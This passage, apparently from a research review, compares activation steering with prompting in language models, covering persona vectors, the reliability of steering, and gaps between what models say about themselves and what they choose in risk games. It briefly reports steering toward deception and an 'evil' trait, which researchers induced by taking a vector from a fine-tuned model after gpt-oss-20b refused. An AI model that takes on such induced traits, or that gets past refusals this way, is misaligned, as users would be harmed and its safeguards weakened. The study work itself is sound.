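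Part of the problem was the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. They looked for features that were active across much of the text in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The steered answers included the concept almost as well as the prompted ones but still scored lower overall, so the remaining shortfall must lie mostly in following the request or in fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of this kind of steering as "controlled damage".

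The comparison with LoRA is generous, because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts and the new topics were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers trained these models to follow prompts. Prompting could therefore score higher even if prompts and vectors acted on exactly the same dispositions, though this hardly matters to someone who just wants the better method.

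### Personality traits, famous people and exact phrases

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, so their results can show where steering falls behind. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, and prompted the same model with text such as "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

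| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Individual behaviours can differ widely from the average for their type. For example, steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, but the average increase across misalignment behaviours was only 2 points.

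The small lead on personality traits is best treated as a tie, because these scores ignore how steering affected the relevance and coherence of the answers. Over all steered answers, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 and coherence 49.3. Two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and about 88 for coherence. Bas and Novak don't break these figures down by type of behaviour, so the damage to answers about personality may have been smaller. They also warn that the judge may have rewarded caricature.

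A fairer test holds the topic constant and changes only how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, a broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". They scored answers much as AxBench does, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for personality, averaged across the three models.

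| Method | Broad goal | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Instruction | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

For personality, both vectors did slightly better than a bare instruction on the two broader levels, but worse than an instruction with examples. On exact wording, the difference-of-means vector was no better than doing nothing. For sentiments such as enthusiasm, difference-of-means vectors did worse than the bare instruction even on broad goals.

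Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the AxBench results, because many of the benchmark's concepts are narrow. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the labels they used tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

These results don't show the kind of double dissociation that would point to two dispositions. They compare many separate pairs of interventions, since each target had its own instruction and its own vector. Using the word "self-authored" is also not a disposition. The broad goals come closest to dispositions, and prompting and steering had similar results on them.

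### Why a vector carries a tendency better than details

Bas and Novak explain their results by saying that steering adjusts dispositions but can't insert facts. A steered model may sound like a scientist without stating what Marie Curie knew or did. The way experimenters build and apply vectors makes this likely.

A difference-of-means vector keeps what the training texts have in common and dilutes what appears in only a few of them. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for a scientific manner, radium and Warsaw. An experimenter asks 20 questions with and without the prompt "You are Marie Curie". The prompt raises the first number by 2 on every question. It raises the second by 4 on one question about her research, and the third by 4 on one question about her childhood. The averages give

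d = (2, 4/20, 4/20) = (2, 0.2, 0.2)

Steering with m = 1 reproduces the scientific manner in full but each fact at only a twentieth of its strength. Setting m = 20 would restore radium to full strength, but it would also multiply the manner by 20 and bring up Warsaw in answers about chemistry. A prompt doesn't have this problem, because the words "Marie Curie" remain in the context and attention can draw different information from them for each question.

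Steering also has trouble with the timing of exact phrases. Suppose the goal is to use "(i.e.," exactly once in a 100-token answer, and steering gives the phrase the same probability at every token. The best probability is 1%, which produces the phrase once in only 37% of answers, never in another 37%, and more than once in 26%. A real model does better because the surrounding words make the phrase likelier in some places than in others, but steering at a constant strength still can't single out the right place.

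These limits apply to one fixed vector, not to every internal intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte got better results by varying the steering strength from token to token, and the trained vectors in the table above sometimes produced the exact wording. Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might have worked better for public figures. If a vector made the model represent the name "Marie Curie" early enough, later layers might retrieve the facts about her as they do for a prompt.

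### The same vector can push some answers the wrong way

A steering vector can work reasonably well on average even if it often has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that how well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset and less on the model. Irrelevant biases contributed to steering's effect on individual inputs, and some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

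Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and attitudes. Each question had one answer that matched the target behaviour and one that did not, and they compared the log-odds of the matching answer with and without steering. Steering lowered the log-odds in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% across the question sets.

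If the vector always raised a single quantity, and every answer rose with it, none of these reversals could happen. So either the vector also changes something else that matters for some questions, or the questions don't all depend on the same thing. Some reversals may have been tiny, since the count includes any drop.

The training texts may help explain why. Suppose two pairs of texts have activation differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which points roughly the same way as both. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (−1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which points away from the second. Steering with that average would tend to push the model the wrong way on questions like the second pair. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the differences in a dataset agreed more closely. In a longer study of the same problem, *Understanding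 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many of the behaviours.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the size of the gap in their training examples and the success of steering, but they did not compare the gap with the spread of the activations, as Braun and colleagues did. A gap of 2 separates two groups clearly if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but hardly at all if the standard deviation is 4.

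Changing the prompts used to build a vector did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same datasets. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that quite different vectors can have similar effects. Braun and colleagues did not measure how often a plain instruction backfires on the same questions, so their results don't establish that prompts are more reliable.

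Some traits hardly respond to steering because the model already shows them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. By this definition, 24 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Because these scores were already near the ceiling, the small gains may understate the vectors' effects.

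Zeng and colleagues also found a case where the standard method for building a steering vector failed because prompting failed. The usual way to build a vector for "evil" is to prompt the model for evil answers, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any. They instead took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which then showed the trait, although refusals still appeared in its written reasoning.

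### A character description can cancel a vector

Frising and Balcells (2025) compared a prompt with a vector directly in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then found directions in its activations that tracked the characters' scores on five broad traits. To test the extraversion vector, they gave the model ten statements, such as "I make friends easily" and "I don't talk a lot", and asked it to pick the five that suited it best.

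Without a character description in the prompt, increasing the best vector's strength moved the model from introverted choices to extraverted ones. When the prompt described an extravert, the model made extraverted choices at every strength, even when the vector pushed towards introversion. Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions dominate steering.

This can happen without any hierarchy if the description and the vector both shift the same quantity. Suppose the log-odds of an extraverted choice start at 0, the vector can add or subtract at most 3, and the description adds 6. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

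| Prompt | Vector subtracts 3 | No steering | Vector adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Describes an extravert | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

The vector has the same effect on the log-odds in both rows, but in the second row the model would still almost always pick the same statements. A stronger vector might have changed the result, but the answers turned to gibberish above the maximum strength. Frising and Balcells also added the vector only at the last token of the input, while the model had access to the description throughout its answer.

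The additive model of Bigelow and colleagues predicts that the vector's effect would reappear if the prompt were weaker. An experimenter could test this by starting with a hint of extraversion and gradually making the description more explicit. If even a faint hint cancelled the vector's effect completely, the two effects would not be additive, and the idea of a hierarchy would have better support.

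The vectors also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, such as a description of a difficult decision, even without a character description. Frising and Balcells inspected these answers by eye and note that personality may show only faintly in such text. The vectors may have failed, or the measure may have been too coarse to detect their effect.

### A model can go back to the question while steering continues

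A model can also return to the prompt's topic partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. The vector was still active, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

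Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of cases. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the topic without restarting.

A prompt can strengthen a model's resistance to steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of its restarts led to a better answer with or without this instruction, so the instruction made the model restart more often but not more effectively.

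The model doesn't need to detect the interference in its activations to restart an answer, because reading the off-topic text is enough. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering in the matched comparison, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. This is therefore another case in which the text and the vector have competing effects, although here steering produced some of the text.

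What happens after the restart is only partly explained by the text. For 447 restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared steered text written in different contexts, scoring it for relevance:

- With no earlier text, it scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, it scored 30.4.
- The model's actual text after its restart scored 54.5.

On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, or from processes inside the model that counteract the vector. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it. Some internal contribution is therefore plausible, although the 26 features are a mixed group and most of the successful restarts still occurred without them.

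A single quantity for how strongly the model stays on topic can explain the recovery but not the restart. Once the model has written some relevant text, that text counts as evidence for more of the same and can offset the vector's constant push. By the same logic, a page about body positions should make further text about body positions more likely, but it sometimes triggers a correction instead. Explaining that requires a second quantity, such as a measure of how badly the answer so far fits the question. This could be a general habit of correcting mistakes rather than a rival disposition towards the topic.

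### One vector under several personas

A prompt describing a character does not always work better than the vector. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. They used thousands of these choices to estimate how much the model favoured each task, then found a direction in its activations that predicted the estimates. The prompts they used for this contained no persona.

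Adding the vector at the tokens describing one task and subtracting it at the tokens describing the other steered the model's choice between them. Under six different persona prompts, this raised the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. It even led an evil persona to choose harmless tasks over harmful ones.

The value of each task explains these choices well. The prompt and the vector both contribute to it, and the larger contribution determines which task the model favors. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a task equal its value minus the value of the alternative. The evil prompt gives a harmless task a value of −2 and a harmful one a value of 2, so the log-odds of choosing the harmless task are −4 and its probability is 0.02. If steering adds 4 to the value of the harmless task and subtracts 4 from that of the harmful one, the log-odds become 4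 and the probability 0.98.

The vector from Frising and Balcells may have worked less well than the prompt because it was meant to change the character the prompt had described. Gilg and colleagues left the character alone and changed how attractive particular options were to it. The two studies also used different models and steering strengths, so this is only one of several possible explanations.

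In open-ended answers, adding the vector from Gilg and colleagues could make the model more evil when the prompt gave it an evil persona, and more contrarian when the prompt gave it a contrarian one. Without a persona, the vector changed the model's stance and willingness to help but did not measurably make it more evil.

A single quantity for evilness, to which the prompt and the vector each add a fixed amount, doesn't fit this easily. It could explain why the model without a persona didn't seem to change. If the log-odds of a cruel answer rose from −7 to −5, cruel answers would still make up less than 1% of the total. But it gives no reason why the same vector should make a contrarian more contrarian. A better description is that the prompt determines what the persona favours and the vector strengthens it:

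log-odds of a cruel answer = g·e

In this account, prompts and vectors influence the same behaviour through two quantities that are multiplied together. The prompt sets e, the vector raises g, and their product is the log-odds of a cruel answer. If e is 2 with the evil persona, doubling g from 1 to 2 raises the log-odds from 2 to 4. If e is −5 without a persona, the same doubling lowers them from −5 to −10, and cruel answers remain rare.

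Gilg and colleagues found that the vector's effect depended on which task they steered. They argue that the vector therefore doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, as the amplification might suggest, because it would then have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered. The vector may instead mark whatever it is applied to as good from the current persona's point of view, which would explain both findings. It would make a single steered task more attractive, and when applied throughout an open-ended answer, it would do the same for everything the persona is inclined to do.

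The steering results come from one model. The same method found a direction that predicted choices even better in Qwen-3.5-122B, but adding it did not shift the model's choices by a comparable amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Qwen's architecture, or that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate.

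## Does changing what a model says also change what it does?

Often it doesn't. A persona prompt, or a steering vector built from descriptions of a trait, can change how a model describes itself in a questionnaire but barely change its choices in a task. Since this happens with both methods, the main split is between self-description and choice, not between prompting and steering. The most detailed evidence comes from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one trait, risk-taking.

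### Personas that change only the questionnaire

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave persona prompts to 12 instruction-trained models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o. One persona was agreeable, and the other was good at self-regulation, meaning controlling impulses and sticking to goals. Agreeable people tend to yield to others' opinions, and people who self-regulate well tend to take fewer risks.

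The researchers therefore tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. They tested the self-regulated persona with a card game in which turning over more cards is riskier. They also gave both personas personality questionnaires and wrote each persona in three styles.

They then measured how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation rise in a score multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona, across the three styles. A value of 1 means the score did not help predict this.

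| Persona | Matching self-report | Matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | 9 to 18 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the self-report analysis included six traits at once and the behavioural analysis used a single score. But the difference between the columns is far too large to be explained by this mismatch.

The small behavioural effects are not very surprising, because the personas consisted of words for a trait and gave no instructions about the tasks. Even in people, a broad personality trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. A model could therefore adopt a persona as fully as a person has a personality and still barely change its behaviour in one game.

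### Is the questionnaire to blame?

Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, so the questions may cover the wrong things for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about what chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers from 25 models grouped into five stable traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate the same traits in a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

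The average correlation between self-report and these ratings was only 0.09, although the ratings, while noisy, were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, while guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. With 25 models, the figure for any single trait is rough, but self-reports clearly still matched the ratings poorly, even on a questionnaire designed for chatbots.

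Self-reports predict behaviour better when the questions are about that exact behaviour, at least within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. They varied the system prompt and the sampling settings, then correlated self-report with behaviour within each model. The table shows the average correlations.

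| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased word association | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the agreement between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour seems to come from having both in the same conversation. The model behaved in line with its answers when they were still in context, but its behaviour in a separate conversation was unrelated to them. In the word-association test, models gave more stereotyped answers in the conditions where they reported stronger intentions to avoid bias.

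In the card game, self-reports and card choices were unlikely to correlate strongly, because neither was very consistent across the two kinds of conversation. Self-reports correlated with each other at only 0.23, and card choices at 0.41. Even if both measured the same disposition, they would be expected to correlate at only about √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31.

Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But nine models' self-reports had failed to predict behaviour across conversations, and persona prompts did not improve any of them enough to predict it reliably.

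A questionnaire and a game are also different texts, so a persona prompt may affect the model differently in each. Steering removes part of this difference, because an experimenter can add the same vector at matched strength in both.

### Two games and two questionnaires

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. It is the closest existing test of whether internal interventions and prompts act on the same dispositions.

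In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Most earn points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The prompt gives the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, and the model states in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the player then loses the money. The model states in advance how many times it would pump.

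The researchers read the probability the model gave to each possible number instead of sampling answers. From these probabilities, they calculated the log-odds of the model choosing more than half the maximum, such as 17 or more cards.

For self-report they used two questionnaires:

- The Big Five Inventory has 44 short descriptions, such as "is talkative", and none of them mentions risk. The researchers added the scores for openness and extraversion and subtracted those for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, because people who take more risks tend to have that profile.
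- The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

The models answered each item separately, and never in the same conversation as a game.

### Nine ways to build a risk vector

The researchers built nine kinds of steering vector from four sources.

| Source | Kinds of vector | What the contrasting texts or situations were |
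|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands to take or avoid risks in the game, or statements of an intention to play for gains or against losses |
| Own choices | 2 | Game situations in which the model would choose a high or a low number |
| Risk descriptions | 3 | Descriptions of a risk-seeking or a cautious person |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Descriptions of the personality that goes with risk-taking or caution, without any mention of risk |

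The researchers built the own-choice vectors without using any description of risk. To build one, they showed the model 32 card boards, ranked the boards by how many cards it would turn over on average, and split them in half. They then subtracted the mean activation for the lower half from the mean for the upper half. For the second kind, they used 60 boards and a trained classifier.

Any added vector disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers also steered each model with eight random vectors at the same layers and strength. For each score, they measured the swing, the difference between steering towards risk and steering away from it, and divided it by the standard deviation of the random vectors' swings. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a swing of 0.30 gives 6.

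A vector passed only if its result was more than 3.5 in the intended direction. That threshold is high because eight random vectors give only a rough estimate of what chance can produce. Each result was an average over 20 variations in the model's assigned role, the steered layers and the way the researchers built the vector.

### What each vector changed

The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and measure passed, and the median swing. The vectors from task instructions and from the model's own choices had a separate version for each game, and each version's behavioural effect was tested on its own game.

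| Source of the vector | Passed on behaviour | Median swing | Passed on self-report | Median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Few | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

Vectors from trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks. Vectors from the models' own choices increased their risk-taking without making them describe themselves as risk-takers. A single quantity that raises both measures can't explain this double dissociation, however strongly each vector acts.

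Stronger steering did not close the gap. Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength to eight times the standard level and compared the trait vectors with random vectors at the same strength. The trait vectors' average swing on behaviour never exceeded 1.3. A few individual combinations passed the threshold at high strength, but not consistently. Some risk-seeking vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card task, while some made other models bolder in the balloon task.

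Where the researchers recorded the activations could also have mattered. They built the own-choice vectors from activations at the token where the model commits to a number, and most of the trait vectors from activations on unrelated text. A vector recorded at the moment of choice might be better at changing choices. The task-instruction vectors provide a partial check, because they came from that same token, yet most of their effect on behaviour depended on cues about quantity.

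### Task instructions and the word "many"

Only the task instructions seemed to change both what the model said and what it chose. But one of the commands was to "flip as many cards as possible", so the resulting vector may have encoded an instruction to give a large number.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for surface features. One came from contrasting the instruction "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards". Another came from instructions to choose a large or a small number in answer to questions such as how many copies to print. Others captured the format of a rating scale or agreement with questionnaire items. The many-cards vector moved card choices about one and a half times as far as the vector from the risk command did, although the instructions used to build it don't mention risk.

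The researchers then removed all 12 directions from the steering vectors before adding them. The task-instruction vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report and 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%). The remaining effect on behaviour did not pass the random-vector test at any strength. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

Quantity may be more than a surface feature here. In both games, taking a risk means choosing a larger number, and the researchers acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. A game in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would help settle this. For example, if the model had to state how many cards to leave face down, a vector for risk-taking should lower its answer, while a vector for large numbers should raise it.

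The own-choice vectors may not represent an appetite for risk either. A model presumably turns over more cards when a board has few loss cards or small penalties. The vectors could therefore make the model represent a dangerous board as safe without changing how much danger it accepts. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit raised a similar problem, because it may have changed what the model recognised about an applicant rather than how it responded to their race.

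The own-choice vectors also kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. A disposition has to hold across many situations, so these vectors seem to control something much narrower, such as how the model evaluates one kind of board.

### Separate directions, shared later steps

The vectors that changed choices pointed in quite different directions from those that changed self-report. Vectors that changed the same measure had an absolute cosine similarity 0.41 higher, on average, than vectors that changed different measures. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of the choice-changing vectors that overlapped with the self-report vectors, 92–97% of the effect on choices remained.

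The directions alone can't show that there are two dispositions, because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath had argued, quite different vectors can have the same effect. In this experiment, for example, the vectors from task instructions and from a model's own choices were nearly at right angles, yet both changed how many cards a model would turn over.

The researchers also removed directions from the model's activations during steering, to see whether a vector's effect depended on those directions later in the model. Removing the directions that the risk-description vectors shared with another source of self-report vectors from the vectors themselves left 72% of their effect on self-report on average. Removing the same directions from the model's activations left 38%. The vectors start out partly separate, but their effects seem to pass through some of the same later steps in the model.

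Some of those steps may contribute to both what the model says and what it chooses. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the model, the task-instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. The researchers don't interpret this result.

The shared steps may have nothing to do with risk. Removing the 12 surface directions eliminated steering's effect on self-report, while removing 12 random directions did not. But removing the surface directions also changed the model's answers without steering, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to turn any tendency into a rating.

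Combining vectors gave more direct evidence that a model's self-report and its choices are separate. When Kocielnik and colleagues added a vector that changes choices to one that changes self-report, the two measures usually moved together, but when they reversed one of the vectors, the measures usually moved apart, in all four models. A model could describe itself as more cautious while its choices became riskier. If both vectors acted on one shared quantity, the two measures would always have moved together.

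The two measures were harder to move apart when the choice vector on its own also slightly affected self-report, which suggests a weak link between them.

### Prompts show the same split

The researchers also gave the models the same texts as system prompts. The seven texts they used came from five of the nine kinds of vector. The own-choice vectors have no text behind them, so they have no prompt version. For each text the researchers calculated the behavioural share:

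share = b / (|b| + |s|)

where b is the change in behaviour and s is the change in self-report, both in log-odds. If a text raises behaviour by 1 and self-report by 3, the share is 0.25. A share near 0 means that almost all of the change was in self-report. The table shows the median across the four models.

| Text | As a vector | As a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command about risk, card version | 0.35 | 0.36 |
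| Command about risk, balloon version | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Stated intention, card version | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Stated intention, balloon version | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker or a cautious person | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Description of risk-taking in six areas of life | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Big Five profile | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Descriptions of a person mainly changed self-report, whether they were applied as a steering vector or a prompt. The texts also ranked in a similar order under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.62 across all combinations of text and model. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, and with only seven texts to rank, none of these correlations was statistically significant.

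This comparison is the main reason to place the split between saying and doing. For most of the texts, the vector column shows lower shares than the prompt column. It should show much higher ones if prompts acted on a model's self-description and vectors acted on a deeper disposition behind its choices. Across all the combinations, prompting shifted the share towards behaviour by a median of 0.12.

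The strength of the intervention doesn't explain the split between self-report and behaviour either. At the standard steering strength, a prompt changed the model's answers about 11 times as much as a steering vector made from the same text. Even so, a description of a person typically changed self-report nearly six times as much as behaviour.

Stated intentions are an exception, because their effect depends on the method. As a prompt, "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" changed choices at least as much as it changed self-report, but as a vector it changed almost nothing except self-report. This may be because, as with the Marie Curie vector, a fixed vector can't adapt to each decision, while a model with the words in its prompt can infer what a gain-seeking strategy means for the current board.

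### Altruism and forgiveness

Vectors for other traits can change choices. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models in the risk experiment. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Without steering it gave $15 on average, and with steering it gave as much as $55. Its explanations also mentioned kindness more and payoffs less.

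This result may differ from the risk experiment's because the vectors were built from different texts. Sun and Zhang used the model's responses to moral dilemmas about, for example, donating to charity and helping colleagues, which resemble the decision to give money away. One of the risk vectors also came from the model's own responses, but those were about free afternoons and deadlines, and that vector did not change the model's choices in the games.

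Among the trait vectors in the risk experiment, the one whose texts mentioned gambling passed the behavioural test most often at high strengths. This also suggests that how closely a vector's source resembles the task may matter more than whether the vector describes a trait.

Sun and Zhang also found a vector that moved the model's words and choices in opposite directions. They steered the model towards forgiveness in a game where it could send money to a partner who had betrayed it. The steered model talked more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, around $30, as a careful first step. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated these responses as more forgiving.

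Ratings by language models need some caution, because models may judge each other differently than people do. For a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with users, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

### Does the risk experiment show two dispositions?

The experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues meets several of the conditions for a convincing dissociation because it used many steering strengths, random vectors for comparison and more than one vector from each source. A general tendency to agree can't explain the self-report results. A model that gave high ratings regardless of the question would score as risk-taking on DOSPERT, which has no reversed items. But the trait vectors also changed scores on the Big Five Inventory, where 16 of the 44 items are reversed.

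The mismatch between task formats is a bigger weakness. In the questionnaires, the models rate a general statement, while in the games they choose a number in a specific situation. Nobody asked the models a question that closely matched the game, such as how likely they were to turn over more than 16 cards on a given board. The earlier study by Kocielnik and colleagues did ask about the card game, and self-reports still correlated only weakly with choices, but that study used no steering.

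The games are also a limited test of behaviour, because the model only states how many cards it would turn over and nothing happens afterwards. Both measures are therefore single answers to a question, one about what the model is like in general and the other about what it would do on a particular board. The balloon game's scores are even less reliable because the models rarely answered with a bare number, so the scores are based on about 4% of the probability they gave to possible answers.

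Open-ended questions about conduct fall between these two formats, and trait vectors can work well on them. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, asked models what they would do in everyday situations, such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. Vectors built from first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", changed the answers more than a personality prompt did in 11 of 14 models. Combining the prompt and the vector worked better than either alone in 13 of the 14. The models only described what they would do, but the results show that a vector made from self-descriptions can affect more than questionnaire ratings.

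The trait vectors also generalised better than the own-choice vectors. They changed self-report on two quite different questionnaires, so they may act on a fairly broad tendency in how a model describes itself. The own-choice vectors barely worked outside their own game. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more than one quantity underlies the models' answers, but it does not show that a second general disposition towards risk governs what they do.

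The results may differ for larger models and for models that act over many steps. Kocielnik and colleagues steered only small models and tested only single decisions, though the prompting studies included much larger systems and found similar gaps. An agent that trades shares for a week reads its own earlier reasoning and sees the results of its choices, so what it has said about itself could start to influence what it does, as with sycophancy in the shared conversations.

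## How far does the comparison with human attitudes hold?

The comparison holds for test results but not, on present evidence, for what produces them. Models can reject a stereotype when asked about it and reproduce it in an indirect test, much as people do. But prompting and steering are ways to change a system, while "explicit" and "implicit" describe attitudes or the tests for them. Getting from one pair to the other takes an argument with several steps:

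1. People have explicit and implicit attitudes, which are separate dispositions.
2. Reasons and instructions change people's explicit attitudes but often leave their implicit ones in place, while some other interventions change the implicit ones.
3. Prompting does to a model what reasons and instructions do to a person, and steering does what those other interventions do.
4. Models, like people, have a controlled process that produces explicit attitudes and an automatic one that produces implicit attitudes.
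5. Direct tests of a model measure the results of the controlled process, and indirect tests measure the results of the automatic one.
6. Therefore, when steering changes a model's behaviour and prompting does not, steering has reached an implicit attitude that prompting can't.

The first two premises are about people, and the evidence for them is weak. The experiment that seemed to give people opposite attitudes towards the same man failed to replicate, and a single new fact reversed implicit attitudes that people had just formed.

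Successful attempts to reduce bias are also easy to over-interpret. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, compares the mistake to one that science columnists made about body weight. They read that some weight changes don't depend only on calories, and concluded that weight doesn't depend on calories at all. Similarly, if an argument reduces someone's implicit bias, the bias doesn't depend only on associations, but it may still depend partly on them. If an instruction halves a racial gap in a language model's hiring decisions, prompts can affect some of what produces the gap, but the remaining half may still come from something they can't affect.

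### What would steering be in a person?

The third premise needs a human intervention to compare with steering. The table considers conditioning, a drug and electrical stimulation of the brain.

| Counterpart | How it resembles steering | How it differs | What it would show if it worked where an instruction had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, such as pairing a face with pleasant words many times | It gives the person no reason to change | The person learns something, so the effect can last | The person's associations have probably changed |
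| A drug, such as a sedative | Its effect is temporary | It isn't aimed at any particular topic | Something that affects behaviour has changed, perhaps mood or alertness |
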